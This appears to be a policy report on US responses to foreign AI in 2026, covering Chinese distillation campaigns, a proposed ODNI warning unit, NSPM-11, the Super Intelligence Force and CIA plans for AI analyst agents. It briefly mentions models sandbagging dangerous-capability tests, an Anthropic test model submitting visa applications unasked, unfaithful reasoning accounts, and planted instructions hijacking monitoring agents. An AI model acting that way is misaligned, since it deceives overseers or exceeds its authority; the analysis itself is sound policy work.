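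NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes how Chinese developers distill American models. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their staff. Resellers known as "transfer stations" hide where the requests come from, and when one route is blocked, software moves the traffic to another. The developers also try to extract a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. By mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to train its own models to reason, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

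The advisory gave American companies three immediate steps, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They should watch for suspicious accounts, such as subscriptions used around the clock at the volume of a large business. They should alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. They should also share what they learn with one another, with cloud providers and with the resellers that route requests. A company could also move a suspect to a weaker model without saying so, but an honest customer who works odd hours might then get worse answers without knowing why.

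The evidence that distillation happened is more detailed than the evidence for how much it helped. The agencies say it made development much quicker and cheaper, and argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. In 2025, Fist had argued instead that V3 wasn't far off the industry trend. It cost about a tenth as much as comparable American models developed eight months earlier, but the industry was cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold every year. At that rate, though, costs would fall only about two and a half times in eight months, and distillation could plausibly explain some of the remaining factor of four.

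### The House report of November 2026

The advisory contributed to a wider inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, whose Republican chairmen published a joint report on 20 November. Over seven months their staff questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. They also held classified briefings and spoke to AI developers, security executives and federal agencies.

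They reached five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance attract them, and no American open-weight model competes on price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply its training data.
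- Beijing promotes open-weight models deliberately, to make other countries dependent on them.
- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in their behaviour and security.

The strongest evidence is that American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs Alibaba models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although it told the committees that it might phase out Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across all American use could be higher or lower, because OpenRouter's records leave out companies that run models on their own machines and those that buy directly from an American developer.

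CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. The Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The committees found a much larger gap, with American models costing up to 30 times as much, but that figure is per token, and some models use more tokens than others to finish the same job.

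The chairmen's claim that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months is weaker than it sounds. They based it on an American developer's report in September that Z.ai's newest model could build attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Five months is close to six, and Epoch AI later estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

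Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, also criticized the security findings, calling them "a bit handwavy" because any AI system might have faults that are hard to detect. He noted that DoorDash already treats everything a model produces as untrusted, and he thought the greater danger was that American companies would lose the market. He is right that the findings lack specific evidence. However, the same undetectable fault is more worrying in a Chinese model, because its developer may have to answer to Beijing, whereas an American developer answers to American courts.

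The report's 12 recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contracts, and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These rules would extend an existing ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies. The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

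Bans would be hard to enforce without a way to recognise the models. The chairmen compared the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but anyone can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into another product. If Congress adopts the ban, a testing team might need to learn how to tell whether a product derives from a Chinese model, which was not on Fist's list of jobs.

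### A civilian or an intelligence body?

Two of Fist's five functions have conflicting requirements. A team needs outside researchers and open methods to judge released models well and be believed, but it needs clearances and secure rooms to combine intelligence with company secrets. Fist tried to meet both sets of requirements by giving a civilian institute a national security job.

The executive order of June 2026 shifted authority towards the NSA by letting its director designate covered frontier models. But developers give early access to designated models voluntarily, and Chinese companies are unlikely to offer theirs to the NSA. Anyone can test their open-weight models without permission, so the argument for keeping the tests secret is weaker. A hospital or electricity company choosing a model can also use a public score, but not a classified one.

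OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the civilian centre more money and support. The company has a stake in the outcome because the centre also tests OpenAI's models. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public.

It probably makes sense to divide the work between civilian testers and the intelligence agencies. The testers would examine every important model that anyone can download and publish what they find. The agencies would look for unreleased models and military users, under the Director of National Intelligence, who now leads their collection on foreign AI. They would need the civilian results as a baseline, and the testers would need the agencies to tell them which abilities to look for.

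By late 2026 the civilian half was unable to do this. The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. The $10 million budget figure comes from the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A $15 million figure also circulates, but its origin is unclear.

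Critics fear that the centre's informal reporting line to the White House will lead officials to soften or suppress findings to suit the AI industry or the president. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for findings that outsiders couldn't trust.

The end of publication does more immediate harm. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports, and Kimi K3 appears to be the last Chinese model whose results it published. In November the House chairmen wrote that NIST had identified a model from Zhipu, Z.ai's former name, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The last Zhipu model with a public CAISI assessment is GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 beat it in July, so the chairmen presumably meant GLM-5.3. If so, the companies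 that use GLM-5.3 and researchers outside government cannot see the test behind the claim.

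## A warning unit under the Director of National Intelligence

Testers can't begin until they have a model, so a government that wants to know about a rival's model earlier has to watch the people and machines that produce it. Rosen and Covino propose a warning unit inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to do this. Their memo, *After Mythos*, was published in May 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

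### The proposal

The unit would join an existing part of ODNI, under the National Intelligence Manager for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies. It would track rivals' computing power, models, research, technical talent and "strategic AI doctrine", meaning what a state intends to do with AI. The work would have top priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the ranked list that guides what intelligence agencies collect. Without that rank, a request for satellite pictures of a data centre might wait behind requests about missiles.

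ODNI would also write an indicators and warning framework with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The framework would list measurable signs that a rival's models are approaching a dangerous level of ability. ODNI would work with the National Security Council to link those signs to responses agreed in advance. Rosen and Covino's examples are stronger export controls and more investment in software that automates cyber defence.

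Under the proposal, ODNI would also combine classified reports on foreign AI with CAISI's knowledge of the industry, and send warnings to federal agencies and companies at the appropriate classification levels. In an emergency, a council would call in outside experts from a reserve corps. The government would vet these experts beforehand so that they wouldn't have to wait for security clearances.

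The memo is short and leaves most of the unit's design open. It sets no thresholds and describes warning signs only in general terms. It suggests at least $84 million a year for CAISI but gives no figure for the warning unit. It proposes identifiers for AI agents on ODNI's networks, so that officials could limit what each agent may do, follow its activity and fix problems when it fails. But it doesn't say whether agents would do any of the unit's analysis.

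### How indicators and warning work

Intelligence services developed the method to avoid surprise attacks. During the Cold War, Western analysts listed what an army has to do before it attacks, such as moving fuel forward and calling up reservists, and watched for those steps. They did this because they couldn't count on learning that Moscow had decided to go to war.

A unit that applied the method to AI would work through something like these steps:

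1. Define the danger precisely. "China has better AI" is too vague to watch for. "A Chinese organisation has a model that can take over a defended company network without human help" is specific enough.
2. Work backwards to what the rival would need, such as chips, electricity, specialists and a place to test attacks.
3. Choose signs of these things that somebody can observe, and make one agency responsible for watching each.
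4. Record what is normal. One more data centre means little in a country that opens them all the time.
5. Agree who receives a warning and what they will do about it.

The fourth step is harder for AI than for armies. Soviet forces held exercises every year, so analysts had decades of ordinary behaviour for comparison. AI companies have a much shorter history, and building a dangerous model would involve mostly the same activities as building a profitable one.

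The surprise over DeepSeek showed that a government needs people who can not only see public signs but also quickly work out what they mean.

### What outsiders can see of a rival's programme

The number of advanced chips an organisation has limits how large a model it can train. For example, a hypothetical company with 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations by running them at 40% of that speed for 90 days. An analyst can compare that total with the computing power that known models needed. But some of the chips may be serving customers. A company can also hide chips by buying them through shell companies or renting them abroad, and it can look stronger than it is by announcing orders it never places. Better methods also make old counts misleading. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, as Fist estimated,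 the same chips can produce a much better model in December than in January.

Analysts can check those figures against electricity use. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the invented company would need about 70 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment of a site that large, and infrared images may show whether it is giving off heat. A developer can make this check harder by splitting the work between several sites, or by building beside a steelworks that uses far more power. It could also run old chips at full load to make an idle site look busy, though that would be expensive.

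Job adverts can show what an organisation plans before it has built anything. If a model developer suddenly recruits experts in power station control systems, analysts should find out why. They should also notice when several members of a university laboratory move to the same military institute. However, secret programmes can recruit through personal contacts or under another firm's name, and anyone can place a false advert cheaply.

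Research papers describe a team's methods and sometimes how much computing power it used. A sudden stop in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Such a stop is a weaker sign in AI because companies also stop publishing to keep their methods from competitors. Papers can also mislead by leaving things out, as US agencies say DeepSeek's did when it reported its training cost.

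Released models give the firmest evidence because testers can measure them. A released model shows only the minimum that its developer can do, since the developer may keep a stronger one for itself or its government. It could also train the public version to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. But developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate their models' abilities, for instance by reporting only the tests that suit them.

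Analysts would study doctrine through military journals, speeches and procurement notices. Governments write some of these to impress or reassure foreigners, so a purchase order is usually better evidence than a speech.

Evidence about chips and electricity deserves particular weight because it is hard to fake, and a false claim about one should conflict with the evidence on the other. But this evidence reveals only large projects. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for cyber attacks may need just a few machines, which satellites will not detect. The private, purpose-built models that Zelikow and his co-authors feared could therefore be the hardest to find, and the unit would need human sources or intercepted messages to find them.

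AI agents could do much of the routine monitoring by comparing thousands of adverts, papers and satellite images with the previous month's and passing any changes to an analyst. However, foreign web pages may contain planted instructions like those in CAISI's hijacking tests, and a rival that knows agents are reading its adverts can write them to mislead the agents. An analyst should read the original evidence before the unit issues a warning. Analysts should also check a random sample of what the agents discarded.

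### From a sign to a probability

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden model past a dangerous threshold. They then learn that a leading research group has stopped publishing. They estimate a 60% chance of seeing this if the hidden model exists and a 15% chance if it doesn't.

Imagine 1,000 situations like this. The hidden model exists in 100 of them, and the sign appears in 60 of those. There is no hidden model in the other 900, but the sign still appears in 135. The sign therefore appears 195 times, and in 60 of those cases the model is real:

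P(model | sign) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 31%

The sign has tripled the probability, but more than two-thirds of such alarms would still be false. If the analysts looked for the sign and didn't find it, the probability would fall to about 5%.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An analyst who began at 2% would reach only about 8% after seeing the sign, and one who began at 30% would reach about 63%. They could agree about what the sign means and still give the president very different advice. Nobody has a good enough record of hidden AI models to calculate the right starting estimate.

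Deception weakens the evidence further. If the rival hid the sign half the time, so that analysts saw it in only 30% of real cases, seeing it would raise the probability of a model from 10% to 18%. If the rival instead planted enough false signs that analysts saw one 45% of the time when there was no model, seeing one would raise the probability only to about 13%.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the original 31% to 64% if it were independent of the first, but often it won't be. A new data centre leads to both chip purchases and higher electricity demand, and it may have nothing to do with a hidden model. An analyst who treats those as two independent signs will be too confident.

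A long list of indicators can also produce false alarms. If a unit watches 20 independent indicators of a hidden model, and each appears 15% of the time when there is no such model, it should expect to see about three of them by chance. At least one will almost always be present, so the unit would need to judge the whole pattern.

### Should 31% trigger anything?

It depends on the response. Let *L* be the loss from acting when there is no hidden model, and *G* the net gain from acting when there is one. If the probability of a hidden model is *p*, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means when *p* is above *L* / (*L* + *G*). With more invented numbers, four responses might compare like this:

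| Response | Loss if there is no hidden model (*L*) | Net gain if there is one (*G*) | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Warn electricity companies and speed up software repairs | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Tighten export controls on chips | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Accuse the rival publicly | 30 | 10 | 75% |

On these figures, the government should have been collecting more intelligence before it saw the sign, because 10% was already above the threshold for doing so. The sign changes the decision about electricity companies, but it doesn't justify new export controls or a public accusation. Sabotage would need much stronger evidence.

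Export controls also can't take away a hidden model that a rival already has. They only limit what the rival can train later, so they are a better response to early signs of a future project, such as a surge in chip orders. Fixing software flaws faster helps in either case and also protects against criminals.

The main argument for agreeing on responses beforehand is speed. If officials have already settled who will do what, they don't have to argue about it during an attack.

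But a rival that discovers the triggers can stay just below them. It can also set them off to make the United States waste money or stop trusting its own warnings. Israel learned in 1973 how damaging false alarms can be. It partly mobilised in May for an attack that did not come, then hesitated in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked.

A warning from the unit could automatically trigger steps that are cheap and reversible. For expensive steps, it should set a deadline for named officials to decide whether to act.

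### What NSPM-11 adopted

Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI and national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, the DNI "shall prioritize" collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. This covers chips, data centres, cloud services, models and their uses, and other countries' AI policies. The Secretary of State must also plan how to share the findings with allies.

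This covers most of what Rosen and Covino wanted ODNI to watch, but the public text doesn't create a warning unit or include indicators, thresholds or agreed responses. A classified annex was due by early September and may have filled some of these gaps.

The NSA's role is protection. By early October, the DNI, the NSA's director, the energy secretary and the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary) were to form partnerships with AI companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. The government might share threat intelligence with these companies, run joint tests of their systems, help them vet staff, and strengthen data centre security. The partnerships are modelled on the technical support the government already gives defence contractors.

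These partnerships could also help with warning. A company that catches someone distilling its model can see which abilities they are trying to copy, and this suggests what they can't yet do themselves. However, the memorandum covers only "willing" companies, so the government may never see some of the most useful evidence.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for AI experts and to start building a reserve of outside talent, similar to the corps Rosen and Covino proposed. It calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities and a place to test AI for national security, if money is available. Its rules on suppliers' control of government AI and on accountability for how that AI is used apply to the agencies' own tools.

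In May the Senate Intelligence Committee advanced a bill to ensure that Congress and the relevant officials promptly receive analysis of how adversaries seek to use advanced AI. When senators asked Jay Clayton, then the nominee for DNI, about the bill, he promised to work with them to provide "the best possible intelligence" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, 2026).

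### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton became DNI on 3 August. On 4 October, Trump put him in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and served as a federal prosecutor in New York. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says he also helped establish a law firm's cybersecurity practice.

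Three other officials lead the Force with him:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its mission is to recommend responses to AI's threats to society while avoiding overregulation and regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Officials expected to leave most AI risk management to the companies, according to Enikos' *Τζέι Κλέιτον*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

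The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption, which makes the report due around 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it due on 1 February.

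According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the meeting set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor heads another on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson is in charge of law enforcement and responsibility. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, will lead a study of AI risks that covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Participants didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account that Stan cites.

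Michael's committee will develop a kind of warning system for incidents at American companies, which would give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's first case was also domestic and involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. No published description of the committees includes tracking rivals' models, which presumably remains ODNI's work under NSPM-11. However, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) describes an interview in which Clayton said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "all have significant technical capability".

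Most of the Force's public activity since then has concerned the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January.

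### A new agency or several existing ones?

Responsibility for advanced AI is now spread across many parts of the US government. Besides ODNI, the NSA, CAISSI and the Force, there are at least three other bodies:

- a group that brings AI developers together with essential services to share information about software flaws, which the White House announced in July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)
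- a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, which Congress required by April 2026 in US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*
- a Justice Department task force on the misuse of AI, including by foreign states, which also serves as the department's contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The head of a single new agency couldn't blame a missed warning on somebody else. The agency could also recruit specialists for this work alone. An existing service might move those specialists to a more urgent crisis, and an engineer who understands large training runs might not want a general intelligence career.

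The drawbacks are duplication, delay and disputes over authority. The NSA would still need its own AI experts to protect classified networks, and the Commerce Department would still test models, so a new agency would have to compete with both for the few people qualified to do the work. It would also depend on them for intercepted messages and test results, which they might be slow to share.

The 2004 intelligence reform gives some evidence for both sides. The 9/11 Commission, whose staff Zelikow directed, found that the agencies had failed to pool what they knew before the September 2001 attacks. It recommended creating a national intelligence director and a counterterrorism centre. Congress wrote both into law in December 2004, and the first DNI took office the following April, more than three and a half years after the attacks.

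The National Counterterrorism Center brought analysts and databases from several agencies into one place. But on Christmas Day 2009 a man whose father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him was still able to board an airliner bound for Detroit, and he tried to blow it up. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the centre had lacked the organisation and resources to do its job. The reform didn't end the turf fights either. In 2009 the DNI, Dennis Blair, lost a dispute with the CIA over who would choose the senior American intelligence officer in each foreign country.

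This is only one case, and terrorism differs from AI in many ways, but the timing is a reason to worry about building an agency from scratch. The commission took well over a year to produce its report, and the first DNI took office nine months later, in 2005. Both periods are longer than the six to eight months by which Chinese models usually trail, so the threat could change substantially before a new agency had finished hiring.

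Rosen and Covino's proposal avoids much of that delay by adding a unit to an existing office. The unit could start with analysts on loan from the NSA, the CIA and the Commerce Department. It would need the power to request new intelligence and the right to see CAISSI's unpublished test results, because otherwise it would mostly summarise other people's reports.

Layoffs at ODNI are a serious problem for this plan. Bill Pulte, who ran the office before Jay Clayton, carried out four rounds of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton to take over as DNI on Monday*. The unit would need additional posts and money, because giving the remaining staff a new title would achieve little.

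On balance, a small unit in ODNI is a better way to start than a new agency. It would be cheaper to build and easier to close if its warnings proved useless. The case for a separate agency would be stronger if the organisation also had to carry out countermeasures, since ODNI mainly coordinates other agencies and isn't set up to run operations.

### One official as spy chief and AI policy lead

Another problem is that Clayton helps decide what the administration should do about AI as head of the Force, but as DNI he is supposed to tell the president what rivals can do, whether or not it suits the administration. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that he will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for an intelligence chief.

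Clayton's policy views could influence the intelligence. Before his appointment to the Force, he had already rejected a pause in AI development because other countries were continuing with theirs, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He has since said that "the risk of not being first is high". Evidence that China is catching up supports that position, while evidence of a large and stable American lead makes a pause look less dangerous. Clayton could distort the picture without falsifying anything if he gave more attention to alarming reports, or if his analysts guessed which reports he would like.

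An episode in October showed how easily the roles can mix. Prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. On the day the arrest became public, Clayton used the allegation, which no court had tested, to support a policy. He said in a press release that the case "underscores why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative", according to Frudd.

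His appointment might also make the companies hesitate to report a security failure to a body run by the country's intelligence chief, especially if they have many foreign customers who already worry about American spying.

Supporters can reply that the two subjects are hard to separate. Clayton has called AI a "national security issue", and a policy lead without access to the intelligence might underestimate what rivals can do. Clayton has also regulated companies, which few intelligence chiefs have done. The Force has four leaders, and the White House set it up for only 120 days. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that he had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington after his first two weeks as its head.

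Before he took office, Clayton also promised the Senate that he would provide intelligence that was "timely, objective, and independent of political considerations", and that his public statements would always reflect the agencies' current assessments. But when senators asked whether he would correct a senior official who made false claims about foreign interference in elections, he committed only to giving policymakers and Congress the agencies' assessments. The public could therefore hear one account of a threat while Congress receives another in secret.

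The objection is convincing for warnings about rivals' models, because people outside government can't check most of the evidence. It would help if a career analyst signed each warning, stated how confident the agencies were, and sent the same text to Congress and the president. The Senate committee's bill could help with the last step. If the White House extends the Force beyond February, it should also give one of Clayton's two jobs to someone else.

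## The CIA's plan for analysts who manage AI agents

AI systems may soon draft the warnings about rivals' models that human analysts sign, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is already preparing for this. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described the agency's plans on 9 April 2026 at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group that works on technology and national security.

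The CIA will build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. They will help draft key judgements, edit text for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards for analysis. They will also sort incoming material and flag trends for a person to examine. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that he expects every analytic platform to have such assistants within two years. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

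Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an attendee's account of the speech, describes the plan as a move from a "human-in-the-loop" to a "human-on-the-loop". The latter usually means a person who supervises and can intervene but no longer approves each action. No published account explains which actions would still need approval.

Ellis also said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists data processing and translation among them. The total is a poor measure of how much analysts rely on AI, because a project could be a small trial or a tool that thousands of people use.

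He also said the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Semafor reported that no human was involved, and The Decoder, citing Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". But SCSP, which hosted the conference, called it "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Legaltech Monitor attributes the report to the Directorate of Operations, which runs the CIA's human spying. If that is right, the report may only have passed on what a source had said, which is much easier than judging whether the source was right. The CIA doesn't appear to have disclosed the report's subject or whether anyone checked it, so the report is weak evidence that AI can do an analyst's job.

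### A more ambitious version

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) goes further than Ellis did. Rachel Grunspan is a retired CIA officer who ran the agency's Digital Futures group, and her co-authors work there as strategists. The article appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but gives their personal views.

They want to replace the intelligence cycle, in which an agency collects information, processes it, analyses it and then delivers the result. Teams of people and AI systems would do all of this at once, in three phases:

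- AI automates repetitive work, while officers learn to supervise it and verify its output.
- AI becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data, while officers choose which hypotheses to pursue.
- AI becomes a strategic partner that monitors events and develops ways to influence adversaries, while officers concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

Ellis's coworkers belong mostly to the first phase. By the third phase, each team would direct itself and act within its mission without referring decisions to superiors. Grunspan and colleagues want people to make the final decisions but also expect AI to "autonomously" detect and exploit opportunities to influence an adversary. They don't explain how an officer could make the final decision about an opportunity that the AI has already exploited, and they report no trials of such teams.

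The third phase also makes the same team responsible for both analysis and influence operations. A team that tried to slow down a Chinese AI project would have to judge whether it had succeeded, and it would have an obvious incentive to conclude that it had. The second phase seems to be enough for studying rivals' models.

The CIA has been buying technology faster. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026), the agency's director, said that it used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new system and at least nine more to assess its security. The agency now aims to finish most acquisitions within six months. That target makes sense when Chinese developers can match a leading American model in six to eight months, although Ratcliffe didn't say how much of the six months would go to security checks. He promised to take "smart risks" and correct course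 as needed, but said that only people can decide which path to follow.

MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that, according to Ellis, the CIA was giving officers advanced models by September. Ellis also said he wanted the workforce to be elite, "minimal" and more technically trained in five years. A smaller staff would have fewer people to check what the agents produce.

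### One assignment from start to finish

No public account describes every stage of a CIA assignment, so the example here is hypothetical. It combines the uses Ellis named with a record-keeping method from The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an article by practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence team. Their method isn't CIA practice.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a powerful open-weight model, and an official asks whether the Chinese military will use it in cyber operations within six months.

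| Step | What the agents do | What a person decides | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Find earlier assessments and suggest narrower questions | The exact wording and the deadline | The question, the date and the analyst's name |
| Collection | Gather the weights, research papers and procurement notices, and list what is missing | Whether to ask spies or eavesdroppers to fill the gaps | The origin of each item and how an agent found it |
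| Sorting | Translate, remove duplicates and flag relevant items | Which flags matter and how far to trust each source | Every flag and the analyst's ruling on it, plus the discarded items |
| Testing | Run the model on set tasks in a sealed network | Which abilities to test and whether the results are credible | The model version, the settings and the full logs |
| Judgement | Set out rival explanations and draft the text | Which explanation the evidence supports, and how strongly | The analyst's own first estimate, the draft and every change |
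| Review | Trace each claim to its source and check the draft against the standards | Whether to publish, after other agencies have commented | Objections, replies and the name of the person who signs |
| Follow-up | Watch for new evidence | Whether to issue a new judgement | The original judgement, unaltered, and its eventual score |

Agents can do only part of the collection alone, because testing a model doesn't show who is using it. In September Ellis called Chinese companies legitimate targets for spying in fields such as AI, according to Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, which relays a New York Times report. An officer would have to decide whether learning who uses a model was worth the danger to a human source. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) predicts that as AI makes electronic messages less secure, officers will return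 to old methods such as dead drops, where one person hides a package for another to collect. Agents can't do much to speed up those exchanges.

The CIA already has some of the sorting software. Its OSIRIS system uses language models to summarise public information and has a chatbot that answers analysts' questions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

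At the judgement step, an agent can check how an estimate is worded more easily than whether it is right. American intelligence standards give probability words fixed meanings, so "likely" means a chance of 55–80%. Software can catch a draft that uses "likely" for a 40% chance, but it can't tell whether 40% was the right estimate. CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-assisted findings, according to The Cipher Brief. Until they settle this, a reader may not be able to tell which sentences rest on a source and which on a model's guess.

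*AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting, so they rely on an intelligence service to find out what happened and make sense of it. When an analyst passes part of that work to an AI agent, the policymaker depends on a second delegation that she may not know about. A good record lets her or an inspector see what the agent contributed.

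That record needs to show which documents the agent opened, which tests it ran and what the analyst then accepted or rejected. The agent's own explanations are less reliable, because a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. *After the Intelligence Cycle* leaves judgement to people for this reason.

They also want to score judgements once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

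Brier score = (p − outcome)²

If the analyst gave a 70% chance that the Chinese military would use the model and it did, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it didn't, the score is 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One result proves little, but after a hundred judgements the agency would know whether its analysts did better with the agents' help. This scoring only works if nobody edits the old estimates, and it is harder to apply to secret programmes, where the outcome may stay unknown for years.

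A full record of AI agents' work would also be worth stealing. In November 2026, news broke that hackers had got into an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts used to study public information. Security experts warned that the analysts' searches could reveal what American intelligence was interested in and what it was overlooking, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. Logs of searches by thousands of AI agents would reveal much more.

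### Sorting 10,000 items a day

Sorting offers the largest saving of time, and an example with invented numbers shows what it costs. Suppose the agents read 10,000 items a day, of which ten are relevant. They flag 95% of the relevant items and, by mistake, 2% of the others:

- relevant items flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- irrelevant items flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- total flags: about 209.

The agents classify about 98% of all items correctly, but only about 4.5% of the items they flag are relevant, because relevant items are so rare. At ten minutes per item, reviewing the flagged items takes about 35 analyst-hours a day, or a full day's reading for five people. Reading everything without the agents would take almost 1,700 hours a day.

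The agents also miss about one relevant item every two days. Checking a random sample of the discarded items is a slow way to detect these misses. The agents discard about 9,790 items a day, so an analyst who reads 100 of them each day will find a missed item about once every 200 days on average. It works better to plant items that are known to be relevant and count how many the agents flag.

If the agency cuts the team from five analysts to two, the remaining two will have 14 hours of reading time between them. The table compares what they might do, assuming that an analyst always recognises a relevant item after spending ten minutes on it, and 60% of the time after spending four.

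| Arrangement | Flags read | Minutes per flag | Relevant items found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five analysts read every flag | 209 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Two analysts read until their time runs out | 84 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Two analysts skim every flag | 209 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Two analysts use a stricter filter | 58 | 10 | 8.5 |

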